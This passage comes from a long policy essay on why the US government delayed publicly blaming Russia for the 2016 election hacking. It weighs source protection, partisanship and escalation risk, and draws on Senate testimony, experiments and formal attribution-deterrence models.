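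Officials were equally afraid of appearing to campaign for Clinton. McDonough noted that Obama was travelling almost daily in September and October to support her. Clapper spoke of "putting a hand on the scale", and Johnson spoke of playing into Trump's claim that the election would be rigged. The committee illustrates that claim with tweets from 16 and 17 October, which came too late to explain any delay before 7 October. Nuland, however, dated the claim to late July or early August. She is a useful witness because she had urged stronger measures against Russia earlier in 2016 and so had no need to excuse the decision to wait.

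One objection is that if a foreign state is secretly helping one candidate, a government that says nothing also favors that candidate, because it leaves the help in place. Officials could reply that an accusation helps nobody if half the country dismisses it as a campaign tactic. That reply works only if the administration had no way to make the accusation look nonpartisan.

### Taking an accusation back

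Another reason Haines gave the committee for wanting a solid finding was that there were "already enough credibility issues in the context of the political season" without the government having to withdraw part of an accusation. A government that accuses too late loses some weeks of warning, but accusing wrongly can do more harm, because the public may also stop believing the parts the government got right, and the accused state gains a valid complaint.

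The more likely a government is to blame the wrong attacker, the stronger the case for waiting. The Arizona intrusion shows that this was a real risk with the state election systems in 2016, and the government might have had to correct itself just as one candidate was calling the election rigged.

But a government can avoid a retraction by accusing the attacker only of what it can prove. A partial accusation does raise questions about what it leaves out. Reporters would have asked whether Russia was also behind the leaks, and "we are not sure" might have sounded like an acquittal. That risk was evidently acceptable, because the administration took it on 7 October. The danger of a retraction therefore justifies the caution about the leaks and the state systems, but not the silence about the break-ins after 12 September.

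### Protecting the source

According to The Press Democrat, Brennan kept the CIA's intelligence on Putin out of the President's Daily Brief because he thought too many people read even that. The few people who received the CIA's envelope had to return its contents immediately after reading them. Brett Holmgren, who oversaw intelligence programmes at the National Security Council (NSC), told the Senate committee that Brennan often delivered such reports orally, and that Holmgren did not get access to many of them until November or December.

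Governments can often protect a source by withholding the evidence and publishing only the conclusion, as the FBI did in the Sony case. That is harder when the conclusion itself could expose the source. If only a handful of people around Putin knew what he had ordered, announcing it would have helped Russian investigators find the informant. This is a strong argument for holding back that one finding.

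The need for protection does much less to explain the silence about the break-ins. Moscow already knew from the Post's June story that the Americans had caught its hackers. The October statement blamed the Kremlin without using the secret, since anyone could infer from the operation's scale that senior officials had approved it. By January the agencies had published the finding that Putin ordered the campaign, so someone had decided that putting it on the public record was worth the risk.

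### Unready responses and WikiLeaks

Secrecy also left the government less prepared to respond. Rice at first limited discussion to a small group that did not include the secretaries of state, defense or the treasury, and added their departments only in early September. She did not bring in Daniel or the NSC's senior director for Russia, who saw the sensitive intelligence only after the election. Daniel's staff, working separately, drew up and circulated a list of possible responses in August. Rice thought far too many people had seen it. Daniel said his superiors then told his staff to focus on defense and pause their other work. The Senate committee called such limits on information understandable, but found that they constrained the response.

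The lack of ready responses is a poor independent reason for delay, since the administration did much to cause it. Nuland testified that her team at the State Department had a full suite of options in July. By October, Rice's group was deliberately leaving its options unfinished. Rice said they planned to finish them after the election, unless Russia interfered further. A government also does not need sanctions ready before it names an attacker. The FBI named North Korea before the Treasury acted.

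A government that accuses an attacker but takes no further action may show the attacker that it can get away with it. That risk is a reason to plan responses early, but a weak reason to say nothing for months, because the attacker can learn the same lesson from silence.

Officials also could not agree on what WikiLeaks was. Some saw it as a legitimate news outlet, others as a hostile organisation that meant to damage the United States and its allies. When a senator asked Daniel whether the administration had viewed it as a news organisation, a social platform or a hostile intelligence service, he replied that it was "all-of-the-above at various points". He added that officials disagreed about how much the people involved understood what was going on. The question was difficult because a government that treats a publisher as part of a foreign attack comes close to attacking the press. But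 the government can name the thief without classifying the publisher, because investigators can establish who stole emails without knowing what the website that posted them had been told about their origin.

### Why rivals keep each other's secrets

The officials' instinct to deal with Putin in private has precedents in earlier conflicts. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew against American forces. The US government detected them but kept Moscow's secret for about half a century, until it declassified a wave of intelligence documents, according to a review in Lawfare. In *Secret Wars*, the political scientist Austin Carson argues that governments keep such secrets to stop limited wars from escalating, and he finds the same pattern in conflicts from the Spanish Civil War to Afghanistan in the 1980s.

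His theory has two parts. The first is that voters and politicians who learn of a rival's involvement may demand a stronger response than their leaders want. War on the Rocks' *Covert Wars, To What End?* quotes Carson's remark that secrecy appeals to democratic leaders who want to "insulate themselves from hawkish reactions". The second is that secrecy lets both states signal that their aims are limited. The state that intervenes does this by acting covertly, which restricts what it can do, and the state that discovers the intervention does it by staying quiet. Staying quiet also avoids what Hudson Institute's *Secret Wars*, a review of the book, calls a "self-imposed requirement to confront the intervenor openly". Both governments can then step back, because neither has committed itself in public.

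The theory fills a gap in the officials' own argument about 2016 by explaining why a bare accusation might be dangerous even if Russia did not mind hearing it. Once the president has named the attacker, Congress and the press will ask what he is going to do about it. Naming then becomes hard to separate from punishing, so a reason to delay punishing Russia is also a reason to delay naming it.

In Carson's logic, a government that stays silent lets the attacker escape blame in exchange for a lower risk of something worse, even though this can look like a reward. The exchange makes sense only if the rival also wants to keep the conflict small and the secret holds. Both conditions seem to have been met in Korea. In 2016 Russia hid its role but did its damage by publishing what it had stolen, so its secrecy is weaker evidence of restraint than the hidden air force in Korea was. The Post's story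 in June had also largely ended the secrecy.

Carson does not present escalation as the "master cause" of all secrecy in war, and Small Wars Journal (2020) notes that he does not apply his theory to every limited conflict or covert intervention. He developed it for outside powers that join a war already under way. The United States and Russia were not at war in 2016. The public that Obama's advisers feared was also divided by party, and many people were more likely to disbelieve the accusation than to demand retaliation for it.

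## The case for naming early

When the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published its account of the American response in February 2020, members of both parties attached complaints that the administration had been too slow. Five Republicans (Jim Risch, Marco Rubio, Tom Cotton, John Cornyn and Ben Sasse) also thought it had been too weak with Moscow, while Ron Wyden, a Democrat, thought it had told Americans too little. These complaints call for different remedies. Punishing Russia in secret, for example, would have met much of the Republicans' complaint but none of Wyden's.

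### Threats without consequences

The five Republicans list warnings to Russia from Kerry on 26 July, Brennan on 4 August, Obama in early September and Rice on 7 October. Russia continued its interference and faced no penalty until late December. They conclude that Putin saw the threats as a sign of weakness, and they call the warnings "yet another red line that the Obama administration drew but refused to enforce". In a joint statement, Rubio, Cotton and colleagues said the delay "enabled further Russian aggression".

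The five senators argue that deterrence depends on credible threats. A threat restrains an attacker only if he believes it, and every threat that isn't carried out makes the next one harder to believe. So they wanted expulsions, sanctions and public exposure ready soon after late July, when they think officials understood the operation. They are right that the government was unprepared, as the whole committee agreed, but they offer no evidence that earlier punishment would have stopped Russia. Public exposure is the only measure they wanted that amounts to naming the attacker, and without a penalty it would have been another warning, though a public one.

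The best-known criticism from inside the administration is also about punishment. Axios' *Obama knew Putin was interfering in the election* quotes a former senior official who took part in the deliberations on Russia and spoke to the Washington Post. The official called the episode "the hardest thing about my entire time in government to defend" and added, "I feel like we sort of choked." Fox 13's *Obama admin ‘choked’ on Russia, former official says* applies the remark to the effort to punish Putin. This is one anonymous official's regret, and it doesn't show whether accusing Russia earlier would have helped.

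Richard Burr, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, was less harsh than some other Republicans. He described Obama's officials as frozen by "paralysis of analysis" but found many of their concerns understandable (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Senate Intel Releases Bipartisan Report on Obama Admin Response*, 2020).

### What voters could have done with a warning

Wyden thinks the public might have read the leaks differently if the government had spoken before 7 October and both parties had condemned the operation. News stories about Democratic emails might at least have mentioned that a Russian campaign was behind their release, and voters could have kept that in mind when Trump praised WikiLeaks. Private companies and the public might also have been more alert to Russian activity on social media.

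A warning can be useful even if it doesn't stop a leak, because it tells readers who stole the material and lets them ask why it is appearing now. One defence Obama's aides give is that by August 2016 it was too late to keep the stolen emails from WikiLeaks. But Podesta's emails had not yet come out, so a warning could still have helped the people who read them.

Wyden also objects to the administration seeking both parties' consent. In September it asked congressional leaders for a joint statement about Russia, but some resisted, including Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader. The leaders eventually sent the letter of 28 September, which warned state officials about "malefactors" but did not mention Russia. Wyden thinks a warning should not need both parties' support, particularly when one of them stands to gain from the attack. Requiring that support would let the party that benefits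 block the warning.

Martin Heinrich, another Democrat on the committee, valued that support more. He thought a broad show of support could have eased the fear of looking partisan, but that the administration could not build it while briefing only a handful of legislators. On that view, some delay to win over Republicans might have been worthwhile if officials had used the time to show them the evidence.

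Wyden's argument is weakest on the leaks. His newspaper example depends on Russia having released the emails, but in September the FBI and the NSA had low confidence that it had. With the agencies' full backing, reporters could have written only that Russian intelligence had broken into the DNC. That would still have been useful to someone reading the DNC's emails on WikiLeaks.

### How secrecy slowed the response

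Clapper and Samantha Power, the ambassador to the United Nations, told the committee that Rice's meetings reminded them of the planning for the raid on Osama bin Laden. Sally Yates, the deputy attorney general, called the secrecy "very cloak and dagger" and recalled that officials did not always identify the deputies' meetings in their calendars.

The raid was a poor model because it had to surprise its target and the few people who knew about it could carry it out, while protecting an election takes state officials, Congress and several departments. Yet Rice kept State, Defense and the Treasury out until September. She also held the first meeting without Johnson, whose department had to help the states, or Admiral Michael Rogers, the director of the NSA.

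Because of the same secrecy, Daniel's staff worked on responses separately from Rice's group until their superiors told them to keep to defensive work. Monaco had given them the task in June, as was normal after a major hack, and Rice's group started its own work in August without telling Daniel. The committee found that until August the administration had also treated the hacking and its relations with Russia as separate issues, which may have kept it from seeing the whole threat.

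Secrecy also delayed the approach to Congress. Brennan briefed the Gang of Eight one at a time:

- **11 August:** Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic leader in the House
- **17 August:** Adam Schiff, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee
- **25 August:** Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate
- **6 September:** McConnell; Burr; Dianne Feinstein, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee; Devin Nunes, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee; and Paul Ryan, the Republican speaker of the House

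The briefings took 26 days, and all four Republicans got theirs on the last day. The committee notes that Congress was in recess, so the eight members could not have met together in a secure room before September. The committee does not explain why Brennan briefed three Democrats in August but no Republicans.

On 8 September, Monaco, Comey and Johnson briefed the same leaders, together with the heads of the homeland security committees, and raised the idea of a joint statement. The Republican leaders had learned only two days earlier that Russia was helping their party's candidate, and the administration was already asking them to speak about it publicly. With more time, they could have questioned the evidence before deciding, and the administration would have learned sooner that they might refuse, though the extra time might not have changed their answer.

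Wyden regrets that the Gang of Eight briefings left no transcript, and notes that federal law provides for such briefings only on covert action, not on collected or analysed intelligence. He argues that if the administration had briefed the full intelligence committees, their members would have sent written questions and pressed for declassification. He has some evidence for this. When the full Senate committee received its first briefing, shortly after the election, several members called for declassification, and much of that information became public in January.

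Brennan limited the briefings because telling two full committees and their staffs would have put the CIA's source at greater risk. But the administration could have told the committees about the break-ins without revealing the secret about Putin's orders, which it could have kept within the Gang of Eight.

### Informing the public before the evidence is complete

The committee's members disagreed about 2016, but they agreed that in future the government should tell the public about a foreign influence campaign as soon as possible after detecting it, clearly and briefly, "even if the information is incomplete". The committee reasoned that delay lets false accounts spread and makes them harder to correct. For example, Guccifer 2.0 claimed on 15 June that he had hacked the DNC by himself, and the government did not publicly dispute this for 114 days.

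The committee also wanted permanent arrangements, so that a warning would not depend on a president's choice in the middle of a campaign. It recommended that the director of national intelligence provide an apolitical assessment of foreign threats before every federal election, a requirement Congress had already made law in 2019. It wanted the government to prepare responses in advance and officials of both parties to support the director's findings in public.

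Senator Mark Warner's office and Rubio and colleagues both left out of their summaries the committee's words about incomplete information, which are the hardest to apply. Information can be incomplete because the government is sure of one part of an attack and still investigating another, or because agencies disagree about whether the accusation is true. The committee did not distinguish between these situations, and a government could safely follow its advice only in the first.

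A later warning suggests the advice can work. Before the 2024 election, a video appeared to show someone tearing up ballots in Pennsylvania. In the short *Joint ODNI, FBI, and CISA Statement*, the intelligence office, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency blamed "Russian actors" and told readers they based this on the information then available and on earlier Russian videos. The case was easier than 2016 because local officials had already shown the video to be false and no agency had to explain a candidate's stolen emails.

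### Whether anyone would have listened

The public hardly noticed the October accusation, which competed for attention with the *Access Hollywood* tape, the Podesta emails and a presidential debate two days later, according to CNN's *Access Hollywood, Russian hacking and the Podesta emails* (2017). Johnson later testified that the accusation was "below-the-fold news" the next day and that the follow-up he expected from journalists never came, Business Insider reports. The House Intelligence Committee called the statement "ineffective" in its 2018 findings. Monaco, quoted in emptywheel's *The October Non-Surprise*, complained that people forget the statement was unprecedented.

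This is a serious objection, because a warning can't help voters who don't hear it, but it applies mostly to the timing. A statement in mid-September would not have competed with the tape for attention, and reporters would have had more than three weeks to look into it before the first Podesta emails appeared. With 57 days left before the election instead of 32, officials would also have had more time to answer questions about the accusation and repeat it whenever new emails came out.

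People might not have paid attention to an earlier official accusation. The Post in June and Feinstein and Schiff in September had already accused Russia, but neither accusation settled the question for the public. An official accusation backed by the intelligence agencies would have been more persuasive, though perhaps not enough to change the way many people interpreted the leaks.

### Errors and hindsight

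An early accusation can be wrong, as one against Russia over the Arizona intrusion probably would have been. But the agencies had their finding on the DNC break-in ready in September, and they still had high confidence in it in December. Later findings have supported it too. In July 2018 federal prosecutors obtained an indictment over the hacking, and that month the Senate Intelligence Committee accepted in its *Committee Findings on the 2017 Intelligence Community Assessment* (2018) that Russia had run a "comprehensive and multifaceted" campaign.

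Racket News' *FOIA Files, Russia Edition* (2025) describes talking points that the Department of Homeland Security seems to have prepared for the October statement. They attributed the agencies' high confidence partly to reports by CrowdStrike, the firm that had worked for the DNC. A sceptic could fairly have asked how far the government had checked the work of a victim's own contractor. Admitting the reliance on CrowdStrike would have invited that question, but outside experts could then have examined the technical evidence for themselves.

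Careful wording also tends to get lost when other people repeat it. On 7 October, Podesta (2016) announced in *Hillary for America Statement On U.S. Government Formally Naming Russia Responsible* that the world now knew of Russia's guilt "beyond the shadow of any doubt". The agencies had said only that they were "confident". A statement issued earlier, with more gaps in it, would have been even easier to exaggerate.

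The critics also know things that officials did not know in 2016. The committee admits that the scale of Russia's work on social media and its attempts on state election systems became clear only later. This hindsight weakens the Republicans' case most. Theft without publication looked like the spying that China had done in two earlier campaigns, yet the Republicans find it "appalling" that senior officials did not recognise the operation before late July. They also blame the administration for missing Russian activity on social media that autumn, though they concede that reports of it may never have reached senior officials.

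Hindsight is a weaker defence of the choices officials made in September, because other people favoured disclosure then and knew no more about what would happen. Some participants in the White House debates argued that exposing Russia's activities would make them less effective. Comey proposed his op-ed that month, and Feinstein and Schiff went public.

### What the government could have said in September

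In a 1 September email later released by ODNI, Clapper described a plan for a classified assessment of cyber threats to the election, followed by an unclassified version for state and local officials. The classified assessment, dated 12 September, includes a section on Russia with the high-confidence finding on the break-ins. Racket News obtained another version, dated 16 September, which it believes was the less secret one, and reports that it contains little about Russian influence. If that is right, the government removed much of what it knew about Russia when it prepared the assessment for a wider audience.

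A public statement in mid-September could have covered at least the following points without going beyond what the analysts had written.

| Subject | What the agencies believed | What a statement could have said |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at the DNC and the Democrats' House campaign committee | High confidence that Russian intelligence services were responsible | Russian intelligence broke into both networks |
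| Leaked emails | Russia probably arranged at least some of the leaks; FBI and NSA had low confidence in this | Some analysts think Russia is probably behind some of the leaks, but the agencies do not all agree |
| Purpose | Probably, in part, to undermine public confidence in the election | Russia probably wants Americans to distrust the election, and may do more |
| State election systems | Two break-ins by unknown intruders | Someone has stolen data from state systems, and investigators do not yet know who |
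| Vote counts | No sign of a plan to alter them; widespread, undetected tampering probably beyond any foreign state | Hackers are very unlikely to be able to change the result |

The table's row on purpose is based on a briefing written for the president on 14 September. The suggestion that Russia might do more comes from a memorandum of 26 August. According to Racket News, analysts predicted in it that Moscow would "probably consider" further cyber operations against American elections.

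Such a statement would have been more candid than the October one, because it would have named Russia's intelligence services as the hackers and disclosed that the agencies disagreed about the leaks. Trump's supporters would no doubt have seized on the disagreement. But leaving it out only postponed the argument, since Gabbard's office made the omission part of its case against Obama's officials nine years later. The statement would have left out Putin's orders and his preference for Trump, so it would not have exposed the CIA's source or gone beyond what the agencies had agreed.

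The documents give much less support for an accusation before September. In a heavily censored memorandum of 3 August, which Racket News also obtained, analysts wrote only that Russia had "the capability and probably the intent" to hack the DNC. Officials could have told the public that month that Russia was the main suspect, in line with the committee's advice about incomplete information. The documents support a firm accusation about 25 days earlier than 7 October, before almost anyone had voted and before the first of Podesta's emails were published.

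## Whether naming provokes the attacker or restrains it

If the Obama administration had publicly accused Russia in mid-September 2016, Russia might have backed off, carried on as before, or done something worse. Officials gave fear of that last outcome as one of their main reasons for waiting. Their private warnings to Moscow offer a first test of that fear, because officials then watched how Russia responded.

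### Five warnings and Putin's reply

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence describes warnings through five channels between July and the election, all of them private.

| Date in 2016 | Who warned whom | Message | Russian reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 July | Kerry to Sergey Lavrov, the foreign minister | Interference was serious and put relations at risk | Not public |
| 4 August | Brennan to Alexander Bortnikov, head of the FSB | Interference would destroy any near-term prospect of better relations | Denied it, accused Washington of doing the same in Russia, and promised to tell Putin |
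| 5 September | Obama to Putin, with only interpreters present | Stop, or face serious consequences | Denied it and accused the United States of fomenting revolutions |
| 7 October | Rice to Sergey Kislyak, the Russian ambassador, with a letter from Obama to Putin | Russia's economy would suffer far more than it had so far | Denied it about a week later and mentioned Russia's nuclear weapons |
| Undated | The American side to the Russian side, over the cyber hotline | Concerns about the hacking and the scanning of state election systems, then technical details | Denied it and said Russia had suffered some of the same activity |

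The United States and Russia had agreed on the hotline in 2013 to keep computer incidents from escalating, and neither had used it before. Rice did not think using it was escalatory. Russia often complained that Washington avoided the official channels, and using the hotline addressed that complaint. The exchange achieved little, since only three of the eight messages had any substance.

Putin's October reply comes closest to the reaction that officials feared. Rice said the only notable thing in it was that Putin "somehow deemed it necessary" to mention that Russia was still a nuclear power. That sounds like a threat, but it is hard to tell what prompted it. Rice had called in the ambassador just before the public statement came out, so by the time Putin replied he had received a private letter threatening his economy as well as a public accusation. The public statement contained no threat,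 so the letter is at least as likely a cause.

### What Russia did after the warnings

Senior officials thought the warnings had worked. Rice told the Senate committee that she saw no sign before the election that Russia "had hacked more stuff" or falsified information. WikiLeaks was still publishing emails, but she believed Russia already had those. Haines thought Obama's warning to Putin had deterred Russia from manipulating the vote.

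Investigators later learned that Russia had done more than officials knew at the time. In October, GRU hackers visited the websites of counties in Georgia, Iowa and Florida to look for weaknesses. Days before the vote, they posed as a supplier of election equipment and sent over 100 emails carrying malware to election officials and organisations in Florida. Between August and October, Russians pretending to be Americans organised rallies in Florida and Pennsylvania and used false Twitter accounts to allege voter fraud. Another batch of DNC emails appeared on 6 November.

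The officials' claims are weaker than they sound. Obama had told Putin to stop interfering, and publishing emails stolen earlier is still interference. The hackers probably could not have changed votes, so the fact that they changed none is weak evidence of deterrence. The voter rolls are a better test, because the hackers could have tampered with them in a few states and did not. Rice was referring to this sort of restraint when she said Russia could have done more and decided against it, though she admitted that nobody could be completely sure why.

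Putin may have taken Obama's threat seriously. Or he may never have intended to tamper with the voter rolls, or may have wanted the access for later use. No American official knew what Russia would have done without the warnings, so their effect could not be measured. The committee concluded only that the warnings "may or may not have tempered Moscow's activity".

The same gap in the evidence weakens the opposite claim, that the October accusation provoked Russia. The Florida emails and the probing of county websites came after the accusation but may not have been retaliation for it. Intruders had been scanning state systems since the summer, and hackers interested in an election have an obvious reason to work harder as it gets closer.

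The administration named Russia 32 days before the election, and the attack on the vote that officials feared did not follow. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a public accusation is very dangerous, because it is a single case and Obama's letter may have restrained Putin at the same time as the statement might have provoked him.

### Russia's answer to the penalties

The State Department expected Russia to answer the accusation and penalties of 29 December 2016 by expelling American diplomats. The next day Putin announced that he would expel nobody, although Lavrov had proposed expelling 35 people.

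His restraint probably had more to do with the next president than with the accusation. Michael Flynn, Trump's incoming national security adviser, had asked Kislyak on 29 December not to let the situation escalate. Kislyak later told him that Russia had moderated its response because of the request, according to the statement of facts that Flynn accepted when he pleaded guilty in 2017 to lying to the FBI.

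Russia did retaliate seven months later. On 28 July 2017, the day after the Senate passed a bill imposing new sanctions, Russia ordered the United States to cut its diplomatic staff in the country to 455 and barred it from two properties. The United States then closed the Russian consulate in San Francisco. The State Department had predicted such tit-for-tat, but it followed penalties. When American intelligence agencies publicly accused Putin himself in January of ordering the campaign against the election, Russia answered with denials. This contrast suggests that Russia minded the penalties more than the accusation, though hopes for better relations with Trump may also explain the mild response in January.

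Penalties can also hurt the country that imposes them. The Treasury advised Rice's group in 2016 that earlier sanctions had used up the options that would hurt only Russia, and that the remaining ones would significantly damage the United States or its allies, notably in Europe. A public accusation alone would not have done that damage.

### War games and surveys

Researchers have used war games, in which players act as governments in a fictional crisis, and surveys about hypothetical attacks to study the risk of escalation. Most participants were more cautious than the officials' fears would suggest.

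The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes a set of games and a survey of 800 people recruited through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. About 52% of respondents chose to de-escalate, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18% chose escalatory options. In the games, players playing leaders in Beijing tended to wait, gather more intelligence and lobby other governments rather than launch cyberattacks.

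According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found in 2019 that people were less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Since the effects were the same, something about the use of computers seems to hold people back. It is not clear what, because cyber terrorism and conventional terrorism produce similar psychological reactions.

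The public is not always so reluctant. In *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, Leal and Musgrave (2023) used a conjoint experiment, which varies several features of an imagined attack at once to see which ones change people's answers, and found that Americans support retaliation in kind. The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022) adds that this support depended a great deal on how much harm the attack did and who launched it. Voters cannot react to the attacker's identity until someone tells them, so an accusation could well increase the pressure on a president to retaliate, though in kind rather than by going to war. This fits Carson's argument that leaders keep a rival's secrets partly to avoid pressure to retaliate.

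These experiments address only part of what worried officials in 2016. Rice and Brennan were worried about what Russia might do, but most participants were deciding how the victim should act. Americans' survey answers are also poor evidence of how Putin would react. The players who represented Beijing are a closer match, but they were deciding how to handle a crisis in which nobody had just publicly accused them.

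Evidence from real operations agrees with the experiments. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen, writing for the Cato Institute, found that past cyber operations had neither caused escalation nor been especially effective. "Attacks do not beget attacks, nor do they deter them", they concluded, in a line quoted by The Washington Post. This finding may not apply to public accusations, because a government can ignore a secret attack without embarrassment, while a public accusation may force it to respond, if only with a denial.

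The findings may also not hold in a crisis. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that the risk depends on relations between the states at the time. They think cyber operations have relieved pressure in the relative peace since 1991 by giving leaders a nonlethal option. SIPRI (2026), a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that cyber operations have mixed with conventional ones in the war in Ukraine and in the 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan and between Israel and Iran. It adds that the effects can spill over to nuclear forces. An accusation during such a war could be riskier than one between rivals at peace.

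### When the victim may blame the wrong attacker

A government that retaliates risks hitting an innocent country as well as provoking a guilty one. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models this problem mathematically. The model doesn't include public accusations, but it helps show what a government gains or loses by waiting for better evidence.

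The model works as follows:

1. One of several possible attackers may get a chance to attack. A successful attack is worth *x* to him, and retaliation would cost him 1.
2. The defender sees a signal, which stands for all the evidence, such as the malware's code and the servers it came from. The defender can miss a real attack, see an attack that never happened, or suspect the wrong attacker.
3. From the signal, and from how often each suspect tends to attack, the defender works out the probability β that a given suspect is guilty.
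4. Retaliating is worth *y* to the defender if the suspect is guilty and *y* − 1 if he is innocent. On average it is therefore worth *y* − (1 − β), and the defender retaliates when β is greater than 1 − *y*. If *y* is a quarter, the defender has to be more than 75% sure.
5. Each attacker compares *x* with the amount by which attacking would raise his own risk of retaliation. He attacks if *x* is larger.

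In step 3, one attacker's behavior affects the others. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more after every incident and suspects the others less, so the others attack more because the risk is lower. Some attackers deliberately use another country's reputation as cover. When the GRU attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea, it used North Korean internet addresses. Wolitzky told MIT News that "imperfect attribution makes deterrence multilateral", and that a government which always blames Russia and China lets North Korea and Iran attack without being blamed.

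Better intelligence does not always reduce attacks. In one of Baliga and colleagues' examples, Iran fails to detect a third of Israel's attacks. Israel attacks at 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50%. Iran then learns to detect the attacks it was missing, but they look like Saudi ones. Iran is no longer sure enough of who attacked to retaliate against either country, so both begin to attack at every opportunity.

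In another example, the United States faces one possible attacker, North Korea, and sees suspicious activity after 75% of real attacks but also during 25% of quiet periods. North Korea values an attack at one third, and the United States retaliates only if it is at least 50% sure. If the United States always retaliated, North Korea would stop attacking, every alarm would be false, and the United States would have no reason to retaliate. Neither country can therefore settle on a fixed policy, so North Korea sometimes attacks and the United States sometimes retaliates.

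The United States then discovers a piece of code that only North Korea uses, but can find it in only a quarter of attacks. Half of attacks still produce the old ambiguous evidence, and a quarter still go unnoticed. Solving the model before and after the discovery gives these results, where *p* is the chance that North Korea attacks and *r* is the chance that the United States retaliates on ambiguous evidence.

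| | Before the discovery | After the discovery |
|---|---|---|
| United States is exactly 50% sure | 3*p* / (1 + 2*p*) = 1/2, so *p* = 1/4 | 2*p* / (1 + *p*) = 1/2, so *p* = 1/3 |
| Attacking is just worth the risk | (3/4 − 1/4)*r* = 1/3, so *r* = 2/3 | (1/2 − 1/4)*r* + 1/4 = 1/3, so *r* = 1/3 |

North Korea attacks more often even though American intelligence has improved. Once analysts know about the code, they doubt that North Korea was responsible for any attack in which they cannot find it, so the United States retaliates less on evidence that used to be good enough.

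Haines's wish in 2016 for an "absolutely solid" finding carries a similar risk. An attacker who expects his victim to act only on conclusive proof has less to fear when the evidence is good but not conclusive. That risk does not justify accusing or punishing anyone on weak evidence. In the model, reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks if the defender can still identify the attackers as well as before.

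Deterrence also improves if the defender can commit in advance to a rule about when to retaliate, although the best rule may involve retaliating less after ambiguous attacks. A public accusation might help the defender commit, since a president who has named the attacker may look weak if he does nothing. Obama's private warnings left him freer to back down, and Putin presumably knew that.

The model cannot show whether escalation is likely, because it ends when the defender retaliates, before the attacker can strike back. But Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, who built the model, warn in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* that retaliating hard after every attack risks punishing the wrong party and could lead to a catastrophic conflict.

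A second model, in *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022), comes a little closer to public naming. It lets the defender advertise its ability to retaliate, and in some cases this deters the attacker. A detailed accusation can work partly this way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Indicting Russia's Most Destructive Cyberwar Unit* points out that American prosecutors showed that the United States could get inside its adversaries' networks when they described the GRU's operations around the world. The attacker learns from such an accusation that the victim can find it, but does not learn whether the victim is willing to retaliate.

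### What attackers have done after an accusation

There is little direct evidence of how attackers behave after an accusation. The Columbia University study of nine hacking groups comes closest to measuring this. It found pauses, which are neither the restraint governments hope for nor the escalation they fear.

An accusation can disrupt an attacker's work even if it doesn't deter him. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions* cites the NSA and FBI's disclosure of a GRU tool for breaking into Linux computers. The agencies told the GRU "we see you" and published technical details that helped others defend their networks. This benefit comes from the details, so a government that names the attacker without publishing them should expect less of it.

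OODA Loop's *Hacking Blame Games Don't Work* (2024) is more pessimistic about naming. It cites Iranian attacks connected with American elections, the Chinese hacking campaign Volt Typhoon, and Russian ransomware gangs as evidence that attackers carry on after years of American accusations. It quotes the security expert James Lewis on why: "You know it's them, and they know you're not going to do anything". These examples count against the idea that accusations stop cyberattacks, but they don't show that accusations have no effect, because there might have been more attacks without them. They also give no sign that accusations make attackers more aggressive.

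Lewis objects to the lack of penalties. RUSI (2025), a British defence institute, similarly urges governments to respond to attacks below the level of armed force with "swifter, timely and proportionate action". It bases this recommendation on a rapid review of the evidence and consultations with experts. Stronger penalties might make accusations more frightening, but they would also bring back the risk of retaliation that Russia's conduct in 2017 illustrates.

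The clearest evidence that an accusation can help provoke an attacker comes from Albania. In July 2022, hackers working for Iran disabled Albanian government websites and services. On 7 September, Albania publicly blamed Iran, cut off diplomatic relations and ordered its diplomats to leave. Within days, Iranian hackers attacked again and disrupted police computers, including those used at the borders. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, judged that the second attack was probably retaliation for both the accusation and the break in relations. It is unclear whether the accusation alone would have been enough, because Albania cut off relations on the same day.

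*Cyber Diplomacy through Official Public Attribution* also uses the Albanian case, together with data on official accusations from 2000 to 2023, but is more hopeful. It argues that repeated accusations can gradually establish which conduct states will not accept. This would take years, so it would do little to help a government that fears an attack next month.

Counting more cases would not fully solve the problem, because governments choose whom to accuse. They are more likely to name an attacker when they expect a mild reaction than when they expect a dangerous one, so the cases on record will make accusations look safer than they would be in general. Attackers also have different aims. An accusation may hurt a state that cares about its reputation, but a gang that attacks for money has much less reason to care.

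### How likely escalation has to be

A government may be right to keep quiet even when it has little evidence that an accusation will provoke the attacker, if the possible damage is large enough. The following hypothetical example uses invented numbers.

A government knows who has stolen a political party's emails. Naming the attacker now would prevent 10 units of harm, because readers could judge the leaks better and local officials would protect their systems sooner. The attacker could also escalate by deleting voters from the rolls, which would cause 200 units of harm. There is a 4% chance he will do this even if the government says nothing.

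Silence is the better choice only if naming the attacker raises that chance by more than 10 ÷ 200, or 5 percentage points, from 4% to above 9%. The original 4% risk is a good reason to protect the voter rolls, but it doesn't justify silence, because the government faces that risk whether or not it names him.

Suppose naming the attacker adds 2 percentage points to the risk, and imposing sanctions at the same time adds another 6 points and prevents another 3 units of harm.

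| Choice | Harm prevented | Added risk of escalation | Expected harm from added risk | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Name the attacker now, punish later | 10 | 2 points | 4 | 6 better |
| Name and punish now | 13 | 8 points | 16 | 3 worse |

With these numbers, the government should name the attacker and delay the sanctions. A government that treats the accusation and the sanctions as one package would wrongly choose silence, because doing both is worse than doing nothing.

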